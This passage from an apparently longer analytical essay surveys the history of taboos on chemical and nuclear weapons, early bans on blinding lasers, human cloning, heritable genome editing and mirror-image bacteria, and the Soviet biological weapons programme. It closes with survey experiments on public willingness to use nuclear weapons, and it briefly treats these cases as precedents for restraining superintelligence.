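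The list of violations also depends on how the banned category is defined. The United States sprayed defoliants over Vietnam, but Price does not count this as a violation because the ban covered chemicals that harm people or animals through their toxic effects. The preamble to the later Chemical Weapons Convention mentions the prohibition on herbicides as a method of war.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and banned making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. Several Arab states refused to join while Israel kept its suspected nuclear arsenal. Price and Tannenwald see this refusal as a sign of the taboo's strength, because these governments attacked the double standard rather than defending the use of gas. Realism explains the convention well, because by the 1990s gas had become the "poor man's atomic bomb" and powerful states with better weapons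 lost little by banning it. But realism is a poor explanation for US policy in the 1920s, when the United States led efforts to ban gas even though its navy recognized that this would mean giving up an advantage.

Governments have changed how they talk about their own use of gas. Germany openly defended gas as no worse than shells. Iraq denied using it until the last year of its war with Iran, and then claimed to support the general rule against it. Price argues in an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that governments which deny using gas help to establish that its use is aberrant. But a denial may show only that a government fears punishment, and the Reagan administration did little to punish Iraq.

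The chemical attack in Syria in August 2013 was the first major deadly use of chemical weapons in an armed conflict in about 25 years. The war had already caused more than 100,000 casualties without outside powers acting, but after this attack President Obama threatened force. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, leaving only six states outside it. Price thought that using gas had never been more politically damaging, but warned that a taboo needs somebody to uphold it. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the convention's inspectors held the Syrian government responsible, which the government denied. Governments still treat gas as indefensible, but this has not reliably protected people from it.

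The taboo against gas also has drawbacks. Price wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2013 that he did not think death by gas was necessarily worse than death by other weapons, and that condemning gas had helped to make "conventional" weapons seem normal. He still considered the taboo worth upholding.

### The bomb that was supposed to become ordinary

In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them. Two years later General James Gavin wrote that they would become conventional because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. Tannenwald takes such predictions seriously because armies rarely give up a weapon that proved useful in the previous war.

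In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists suggested in the Franck report that public opinion might make the atomic bomb unusable, as it had done with poison gas. After Hiroshima, American officials worried that people would compare the bomb to gas, and the War Department tried to play down the evidence of radiation sickness. In 1948 a UN commission officially put the bomb in the same class as gas by defining "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radiological, chemical and biological weapons.

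Tannenwald describes four pathways by which the taboo developed:

- Pressure from society. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, a protest movement spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. Fear of fallout in bones and milk made the bomb seem less like an explosive and more like a poison.
- Power politics conducted in moral language. The Soviet Union repeatedly proposed banning nuclear weapons, which the United States depended on more heavily. The communist-led Stockholm petition of 1950 gathered 500 million signatures.
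- The choices of individual leaders. Truman gave a civilian commission custody of the bombs in 1946 and kept the decision to use them for himself. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, privately advised two presidents never to use them first.
- Repetition. Each crisis that passed without nuclear use made the next use harder to justify, whatever the original reason for restraint.

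The American government fought hard against the emerging taboo. In October 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council decided to treat nuclear weapons as just as available for use as other munitions, and in December 1954 NATO adopted a policy of using them first. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, argued publicly for years that small nuclear weapons were not weapons of mass destruction. Military plans changed, but by the mid-1950s most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first. In 1958 Eisenhower told advisers that the new bombs were not as powerful as world opinion.

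Realists can easily explain the second pathway, since the Soviet Union had the larger conventional army and so had less to lose from a ban on nuclear weapons. Tannenwald agrees, but argues that American leaders could have dismissed the Soviet proposals as propaganda if Western protesters and developing countries had not been making the same demand.

Repeated restraint can create a taboo even when the restraint had nothing to do with morality. This complicates the debate, because deterrence, shortages and luck can then be causes of the taboo as well as rival explanations for the restraint. The order of the presidents was part of that luck. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had come before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

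### Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

In 1945, anyone who doubted that the atomic bomb should be used had to make the case against it. Tannenwald reports that most officials who knew about the bomb assumed they would use it when it was ready. The firebombing of Tokyo that March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately in Hiroshima. About 86 percent of Americans approved of the atomic attacks. Truman was less comfortable. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

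Five years later, Chinese troops entered the Korean War and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Joint Chiefs gave military reasons for not using the bomb: they had too few to spare any from Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. These reasons might well have been enough. Tannenwald replies that officers who wanted to use the bomb saw far more targets than officers who did not, and that in March 1951 a research team reported many large ones. She adds that the army was unready for tactical nuclear war partly because of Truman's reluctance. Truman also refused to use an atomic bomb on a dam on the Yalu River after the air force's largest conventional bomb had barely damaged it.

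When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the United States had far more atomic bombs, and he had fewer qualms about using them. His National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring. He and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, and Dulles admitted that they could not use one in the current state of world opinion. The records were secret, so the two men were not saying this to influence the enemy. In May the council nevertheless approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China. As General Collins outlined it, American forces would break both taboos by using mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and then hitting them with atomic weapons.

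A few weeks later China agreed to acceptable terms, so nobody knows whether the taboo would have held. Tannenwald claims only that it prevented casual use of the bomb and gained time. That seems fair, but the American government also grew bolder once its stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, as we would expect if scarcity explained its earlier restraint.

Vietnam is her strongest case. The United States had plenty of warheads, and small ones could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Russian or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them. In September 1967 his successor's deputy listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last, which he called "virtually unthinkable", was to create a wasteland in part of North Vietnam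 with small nuclear weapons. When General Westmoreland set up a secret group in 1968 to study nuclear options for the besieged marines at Khe Sanh, Washington quickly shut it down for fear of a leak.

The physicist Samuel Cohen met the same resistance in 1965, when he told State Department planners about hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the enemy. In one version, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners unanimously opposed the idea. Cohen concluded that the taboo was against setting off any nuclear explosive in anger, regardless of where it exploded or what it did.

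The best rival explanation for why the Johnson administration did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam is fear of a wider war with China, which Tannenwald accepts as a real constraint. But the Joint Chiefs thought this risk much lower than the civilians did, and the decision lay with civilians who already found nuclear weapons abhorrent. In 1997 McNamara insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision, and that nuclear use was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Tannenwald finds his denial about world opinion implausible, and a former official would have reason to want people to believe it.

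President Nixon probably did not share the nuclear taboo. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few associates planned Operation Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge antiwar protests in October. His chief of staff apparently opposed using nuclear weapons mainly because he thought it might cost Nixon the 1972 election.

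US officials barely discussed using nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. President Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not retaliate with them even if Iraq used chemical weapons, although his government deliberately left Iraq uncertain about this. When the secretary of defense asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied that they should not even think about it. But the coalition could win without nuclear weapons, and Tannenwald concedes that no emergency arose that would have tested a taboo. She argues that the United States had such good conventional alternatives partly because it had stigmatized nuclear weapons. This may be true, although armies have many other reasons to want accurate conventional weapons.

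### How well the rivals do

Deterrence explains why the two superpowers did not attack each other once both could retaliate. It does not explain why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, or why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them, since neither enemy had nuclear weapons. It also does not explain why countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that had them. Tannenwald suggests that China in 1950, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1991 may have counted partly on the norm to protect them. That would be hard to show for China, because the norm had barely begun to form by 1950.

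The most serious rival to the taboo explanation is the political scientist T. V. Paul's "tradition of non-use". The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarizes his argument that nuclear states deter themselves because the consequences of nuclear use are so horrendous that the user's reputation would suffer badly. A review of his book, Paul (2009), describes leaders who worried far more about antagonizing other states than about violating a moral taboo. Scott Sagan also prefers the term "tradition", and stresses prudence and the fear of setting a precedent.

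The table rates how well each rival explanation accounts for the main decisions without appealing to a taboo. The ratings are rough, and "partly" covers a wide range of cases.

| Decision | Fear of retaliation | Doubtful military use | Reputation and prudence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gas between Germany and the Western Allies, 1939–45 | Well | Partly | Partly |
| No American gas in the Pacific | Badly | Badly | Partly |
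| Truman in Korea, 1950 | Partly | Well | Well |
| Eisenhower in Korea, 1953 | Badly | Partly | Well |
| Johnson in Vietnam | Partly | Badly | Partly |
| Nixon in Vietnam, 1969 | Badly | Badly | Well |
| Bush in the Gulf, 1991 | Badly | Well | Well |

Concern for reputation explains the restraint of Eisenhower and Nixon at least as well as the taboo does, since both wanted more freedom to use the bomb and feared what others would say. It explains the Johnson administration less well, because officials there refused even to analyse nuclear options in private. Reputation could still explain that refusal, though less directly, because analysis can leak, as it did during the siege of Khe Sanh. The rejection of Cohen's more unusual weapons is harder to explain by reputation, since a cautious official could at least have asked how allies would react to them.

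Paul's account also depends on disapproval, because a country loses its reputation by using a nuclear weapon only if other people think this is worse than using a conventional weapon that does the same damage. So a leader like Nixon may act from calculation alone, but the consequences he weighs depend partly on other people's moral beliefs. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether leaders share the norm or only take into account that others do. The records suggest that Truman and McNamara shared it and that Eisenhower and Nixon did not.

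### Contestation and nuclear threats since 2022

Sagan argues that a violation easily disrupts a tradition, whereas a taboo can survive one. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo could survive an attack by terrorists or an outcast state, if other governments treated it as an aberration and did not respond in kind. She considers it more fragile than the incest taboo, however, because a nuclear attack would be public and the society of states is small. The incest taboo survives because violations happen mostly in private and the rest of a large society goes on condemning them.

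Gibbons and Lieber (2018) are more pessimistic. *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* compares the taboo with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing and concludes that the taboo is much more fragile than most analysts think. The norm against strategic bombing is an example of a prohibition that failed, which Price and Tannenwald lacked. By 1945, destroying whole cities had become so normal that the atomic bomb hardly seemed a departure.

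Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia has threatened to use tactical nuclear weapons there. Larkin and Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, see these threats as part of a wider upheaval in which arms control is breaking down and the United States, Russia and China are all investing in smaller, more precise nuclear weapons. They argue that people live with many norms, some of which conflict, and can choose between them. An official could, for example, make a moral case against the taboo by arguing that one small, precise nuclear strike would kill fewer people than months of conventional fighting.

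This argument has a long history. In the Senate debate on the Geneva Protocol, David Reed complained that a ban on gas would force Americans to blow up or bayonet enemies whom they could have blinded for an hour. Dulles defended small nuclear weapons in similar terms in 1957, as did a few commentators during the Gulf War. The argument has failed each time, but nuclear weapons are now more accurate, and survey experiments suggest that public aversion to using them has limits. Larkin and Goddard describe three camps, and Goddard says nobody knows which is right. The first wants precise weapons to deter Russia or North Korea from using theirs, the second fears such weapons would make nuclear war more likely, and the third thinks even the smallest will remain unusable.

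Russia has not carried out its nuclear threats. Its restraint is weak evidence for the taboo because it may have had other reasons to hold back, such as fear of a NATO response, little expected military gain, or a wish to keep the goodwill of China and India. The reaction to the threats is somewhat better evidence. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group that includes Russia, declared in Bali that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was inadmissible. But governments that face no choice about using such weapons can easily say this. Tannenwald warned in 2005 that relying on nuclear threats and talking loosely about the weapons' usefulness could weaken the taboo even if nobody used them.

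### What the two cases have in common

In both cases, people put the weapon in a class of its own and prohibited any use of it, so anyone defending a small or humane use had to argue against a simple rule. Diplomats singled out gas early, before any army had it, and Truman and the UN set the bomb apart within three years of Hiroshima, while the United States still had few bombs. Both taboos then grew stronger over long periods of non-use, which were partly due to fear and luck. In both cases, respectable governments came to see abstaining as a mark of civilization. It also helped that states had other ways to fight, so no government had to give up the ability to wage war.

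The taboos on chemical and nuclear weapons have different origins. The ban on gas was led by diplomats and began as international law, which later shaped national policy. The nuclear taboo began largely in American politics and in protest, and no general treaty yet binds the nuclear powers not to use their weapons. Price and Tannenwald think the early law is perhaps the main reason gas was successfully stigmatized, which makes gas the closer precedent for prohibiting superintelligence before it exists. Yet they judged the nuclear taboo stronger and more widespread, despite its weaker legal basis.

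The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans everyone from having chemical weapons, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being. Armies never fully built gas into their plans, and being unprepared made it easier not to use it. The American armed forces, by contrast, have planned around nuclear weapons since the late 1940s. Price and Tannenwald found the nuclear norm mainly among civilian leaders and the public, and much less among the officers who would have to carry out an order to use the weapons.

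## Historical cases: technologies restricted before they spread

The taboos on gas and nuclear weapons are mainly norms against use, which apply to people who own a weapon or could easily get one. A norm against creation forbids making a technology at all. It has to influence laboratories and funding committees before the technology has hurt anybody, so its supporters cannot cite a disaster like Hiroshima. Violations are also harder to detect, because a laboratory can work unnoticed for years, whereas an army can seldom keep a gas attack secret for long.

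### Blinding lasers

A blinding laser destroys part of the retina of the person it hits. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments had not heard of such weapons and took them for science fiction. The ICRC became the main campaigner for a ban.

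Opponents of a ban on blinding lasers argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, much as Liddell Hart had defended gas. The ICRC responded with a brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with gassed soldiers from the First World War on the cover. The norm against blinding lasers drew some of its force from the existing norm against gas.

The United States still opposed a ban in January 1995. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "laser disturber" for sale at an arms fair, and its leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major use. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human rights campaigners publicized the American programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense. According to Human Rights Watch (1995), the government approved a contract for fifty prototypes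 on 31 August. The next day the Pentagon announced that it prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently, and in October it cancelled the programme.

The best-known ban on a weapon before its spread is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which states adopted on 13 October 1995. It forbids them to use, or transfer to anyone, lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's functions. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification, which nobody had time to negotiate, so the proposal was dropped. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, the protocol does not prevent states from developing or stockpiling the weapons, so it is still largely a norm against using them.

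Armies gave up little. They kept their laser range-finders and target designators, and the protocol exempts accidental blinding by lasers aimed at optical equipment. American officials had drafted much of the definition, and the Pentagon said it wanted to stop a dangerous new weapon from proliferating. These facts fit a realist explanation. But the United States had the same interest in keeping lasers for other purposes in January, when it opposed the protocol, as in September, when it supported it. The changes in between were the publicity, the pressure from Congress and the appearance of a Chinese competitor, so norms and interests both played a part.

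The Hague declaration of 1899 on gas shells, like the later ban on blinding lasers, prohibited a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. Doswald-Beck overlooks it in calling the laser ban the first of its kind since 1868. The declaration is a less encouraging precedent than the laser ban, which has done better so far because no army is known to have used such lasers to blind enemy troops on any scale. The distinction between banned and permitted lasers is unclear, though, because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one.

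### Cloned and edited babies

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They used 277 reconstructed eggs to get one lamb. Religious leaders, doctors and many scientists called for a ban on cloning people. Within a month President Clinton had barred federal money for human cloning, and that November a UNESCO declaration said that states should not permit it. Dozens of countries have since made it illegal.

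In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against human reproductive cloning. Almost every government agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, China and others refused to give up. The treaty failed because of this disagreement, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

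Nobody has produced a cloned child. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced one in 2002 but never offered any evidence. People gave up little by not cloning humans, because infertile couples had other treatments and most cloned animal embryos die. This only partly explains the restraint, since some people pay large sums to clone their pets and a few would presumably pay to clone themselves. Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018, which suggests that the biology is no longer much of an obstacle.

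Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV.

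He seems to have expected some acclaim, but more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too, the Russian authorities did not let him go ahead.

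A constructivist would argue that the violation strengthened the norm, because the reaction turned professional advice into criminal law. China also had an interest in protecting its scientists' reputation, but that reputation was at risk only because others already considered the experiment shameful. The norm did much less to prevent the violation or expose it early. Several American scientists knew of He's plans but did not make them public.

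The law professor Henry Greely, in Stanford FSI's *Health Policy Forum*, says that expert guidance on human genome editing has largely held. This is fair, but the guidance may become harder to uphold. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening their embryos, so they lose little from the ban. Editing that was safe and could lower the risk of many common diseases would be much more attractive, and in 2025 several American start-ups said they were working towards it. The 2015 statement was also conditional, and better technology would meet one of its conditions.

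### Mirror-image bacteria

All known organisms use left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, and most experts think it will take ten to thirty years. Some biologists used to look forward to it. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, early enthusiasts imagined a separate industrial biology that natural viruses could not infect. American, Chinese and European public funders supported work in this direction.

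In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life, which some of them had worked towards. Immune systems might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, and the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and kill people, animals and plants. The following year, two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody still trying to create mirror life.

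By April 2025, 96 experts from more than twenty countries had endorsed an appeal that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not fund research to create it. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In July the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to a policy on dangerous biological research. The policy does not forbid privately funded work, since doing so would require a new law, and it does not restrict most purely computational design.

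This norm is unusual because its entrepreneurs would otherwise have done the forbidden work themselves. It is also held almost entirely by experts. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, quotes the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth, who had expected a public outcry and was shocked when none came. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers dissented because they doubted it was prudent to call for a moratorium so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible.

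*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) describes mirror life as a rare chance to stop a global threat before it emerges. Nonproliferation usually means keeping other countries from getting what a few already have, which would offer little protection against mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It recommends that the United States commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. That commitment is defensible on self-interest alone, since a mirror bacterium would be as dangerous to the country that made it as to its enemies.

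The end point, a finished mirror organism, is clear, but it is unclear which steps towards it should be restricted. Mirror proteins and other mirror molecules may make longer-lasting medicines, and the scientists who issued the warning want that research to continue, though they admit they do not know exactly where it should stop. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel at which one adviser preferred clear, narrow red lines to sweeping frameworks. The dispute over cloning treaties supports that advice, but a narrow line at the finished organism would let laboratories get very close to making one.

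The norm has spread quickly so far, but nobody has had to give up much to follow it, since no laboratory could have built a mirror bacterium in these two years.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 sets a norm against creating biological weapons. It bans their development, production and stockpiling. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make civilian medicines.

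In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme to British intelligence, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. South Africa also developed biological weapons in secret in the 1980s.

The convention had no inspectors, and whether it allows an activity depends on the activity's purpose. A government may keep dangerous microbes to develop vaccines, so an outsider could not tell from the equipment alone what a laboratory was for. Realists can easily explain the failure by arguing that the Soviet government saw a military advantage and little risk of being caught.

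The two superpowers' different judgments of biological weapons are harder to explain by power alone. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because his advisers thought they added little to the American nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but judged biological weapons differently. How much a state gives up by not building something is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and states with similar arsenals can disagree about it.

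The Soviet government never used its biological weapons in war, as far as anyone knows. Deterrence may have been a bigger reason than any norm, but a state can evidently follow a rule against using such weapons for decades while continuing to break the rule against making them.

### What the successful cases share

The ratings in this table are rough.

| Case | Clarity of the line | Forgone benefit | Who could cross it | Would others notice? | Result |
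|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Fairly clear, but blurred by dazzling lasers | Small | Several armies and arms firms | Use, probably; stockpiling, no | Has largely held |
| Human cloning | Very clear | Small | Probably a few specialized laboratories | Only if somebody talks | Has held |
| Heritable genome editing | Clear | Small now, perhaps large later | Many fertility laboratories | Only if somebody talks | Broken in 2018, then strengthened |
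| Mirror bacteria | Clear at the end, vague on the way | Small, though once thought larger | Nobody yet | Perhaps too late | Untested |
| Soviet biological weapons | Vague, because it depended on purpose | Large in Soviet eyes | Many states | Not reliably for years | Failed |

Of these factors, forgone benefit fits the results best. Visibility fits less well, since the norm against cloning has held even though a secret clone would be hard to detect. Having few capable actors does not guarantee success, because one determined government was enough to defeat the ban on biological weapons. A clear line mattered most after a violation, because nobody could argue that He's twins fell outside the rule, whereas Soviet officials could present weapons laboratories as medical ones. These are only impressions from five cases, and it is too early to count mirror bacteria as a success.

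### Was restraint easy because nobody wanted the technology?

Anyone who searches history for restraint will mostly find technologies that few people wanted, and may wrongly credit norms for the restraint. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, offers the best material for testing this. It argues that a larger bias leads people to underestimate how often states show restraint, because they remember the weapons that states built, while abandoned proposals get little attention and later observers assume they would never have worked.

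Both biases can exist at once, because the one Maas describes concerns how often restraint happened and the suspected one concerns how difficult it was. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but many still need analysis, so the difficulty of restraint cannot be judged from the number alone.

Many of Maas's examples look like technologies that were easy to give up. Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would have been of little use to a government that hoped to survive the war. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Poor batteries explain the decline of early electric cars at least as well as Maas's explanation, a preference for petrol engines because they seemed more masculine. He accepts that cost or doubts about feasibility seem to have decided some cases, and finds that treaties, reputation,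 public pressure or real concern about risk were factors in only a few.

Other examples are harder to dismiss because the technologies were clearly useful. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered, even though the bomb gives a state power. The power of other states explains part of this record, however. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection, and it pressed them to stop.

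People have also condemned some technologies and later accepted them. In the 1970s, many doctors and clergy objected to in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory. But the first IVF baby was born healthy in 1978, infertile couples wanted the treatment, and more than ten million children have since been born through it. Because the opposition failed, IVF rarely appears in lists of technologies that were restrained. Its acceptance is a worrying precedent for defenders of the norm on genome editing.

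Norms have helped to restrain technologies that people had some reason to want, but there is little evidence that they can do so alone when the expected benefit is very large. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing during that time, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weak or absent for AI, where each more capable model can be sold.

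## Survey experiments and polls: what people refuse to accept

The norms that have held so far mostly required people to give up little, and history seldom shows what would have happened if they had required more. Survey experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. A researcher divides a sample at random, gives each group a version of the same scenario in which only the size of the sacrifice differs, and compares the answers. Because the groups are assigned at random, a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the change in the scenario.

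### How to tell a taboo from a calculation

Survey experiments can test for a taboo by asking people whether a government should destroy a target with an ordinary weapon or a forbidden one, and varying how much more effective the forbidden weapon is. Support for the forbidden weapon should rise with its advantage among people who weigh benefits against harms, while people who hold a taboo should refuse it however well it works.

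Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, ran this test on Americans. Respondents read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 percent chance of success, and only the conventional attack's chance varied between groups.

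| Chance that the conventional strike works | Chance that the nuclear strike works | Respondents who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 19% |
| 70% | 90% | About 39% |
| 45% | 90% | About 51% |

Only a fifth of the group in the first row chose the nuclear strike. If nobody had minded nuclear weapons, the group would have had no reason to prefer either strike and should have split about evenly, so most people did have some aversion. But across the whole range, every ten points of extra effectiveness led about another 7 percent of respondents to choose the nuclear strike. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the aversion is weak and has few characteristics of a taboo.

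Still, about half of the last group chose a conventional strike only half as likely to work. A rising average shows that many people hold no taboo, but the people who still chose the conventional strike may hold one. Press, Sagan and Valentino think opponents of nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. They reasonably count this as calculation. But anyone who worries about a precedent must also believe there is some restraint worth preserving.

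### Hiroshima replayed in Iran

In July 2015 Sagan and Valentino gave Americans a harsher choice, modelled on the one President Truman faced in 1945. They published the results two years later as *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In their story, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war and thousands of American soldiers die. The president can either march on Tehran, which would kill another 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender.

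In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino summarize a survey experiment in which 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to a ground war. When a different group read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 percent preferred the bombing. The eleven-point difference reflects aversion to nuclear weapons in particular, and it was too small to change the majority's preference.

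A third group read about a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that fewer than half preferred the strike to the invasion, but 60 percent would have approved of the strike. Approval can be higher than preference because people may back a president's decision that they would not have made themselves.

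One result fits neither a taboo nor a calculation about lives. Sagan and Valentino also offered some respondents a peace deal, under which Iran's supreme leader would give up political power but remain a spiritual leader, safe from prosecution. The deal would have saved American soldiers without killing anyone. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1 percent took the deal and 40.3 percent still preferred the nuclear strike. Some respondents wrote comments like "Kill the cockroaches", and those who believed in retribution were more likely to support the strike. The desire for revenge can therefore raise support for a forbidden act even when the act has no practical advantage, and the simple test doesn't account for this.

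Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, object that the experiment forced people to choose between two terrible options. They repeated the experiment but let some respondents say in their own words what they would do. According to UMass Amherst, most of these respondents rejected both options and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. Many could not believe that anyone would suggest attacking a city. Over 80 percent agreed that civilians should never be the object of an attack. Respondents who had to think about law or ethics before they decided were much less likely to approve the strike.

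This is good evidence that a norm exists, but it counts against calling that norm a taboo, because people who held a taboo would hardly need reminding of it. Montgomery concludes that norms matter when somebody invokes them. In a real war somebody probably would, but supporters of the strike would also be making their case. In a related study, Carpenter and Montgomery found that question order also has an effect in the other direction. People who had just considered bombing the Iranian city were much more likely to say that bombing civilians is legal.

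Another weakness of invented scenarios, according to Gelpi and Assaf (2020), is that they lack real political stakes and context. Before the 2016 election, they ran an experiment using Donald Trump's real statements about nuclear weapons, so that respondents' party loyalties could affect their answers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws on a series of experiments since 2019 that vary the Iran scenario. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that much depends on the context and the individual. If so, any single percentage from this literature is a poor guide to what the public would accept in the next crisis.

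### Outside the United States

*Kettles of Hawks*, by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, which found that Americans were not unusual. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, with the French and Americans in between. In every country, a majority or close to one would support using nuclear weapons when they worked better than conventional ones. Support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose, and absolute prohibitions had little influence on the answers.

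In experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz (2024) found that support for using nuclear weapons was no lower when the user was an ally or partner than when it was the respondents' own government. He reports in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. He notes that none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons. The result casts doubt on the idea that world opinion would punish a country for breaking the nuclear taboo, at least if that country was an ally or partner.

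Russians were more reluctant. For *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Smetana and Onderco (2024) surveyed 1,600 people through the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. In one scenario, the Russian army would lose a war in the Baltics unless it struck a NATO base in Poland with a nuclear weapon, and 71 percent rejected the strike. In another, Russia would lose Crimea unless it used a nuclear weapon against a military target in Ukraine, and 72 percent rejected the strike. If people had mainly feared retaliation, more of them should have accepted the strike in Ukraine, which NATO has no duty to defend. Sixty-four percent also opposed a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea, which would presumably have killed few people or none.

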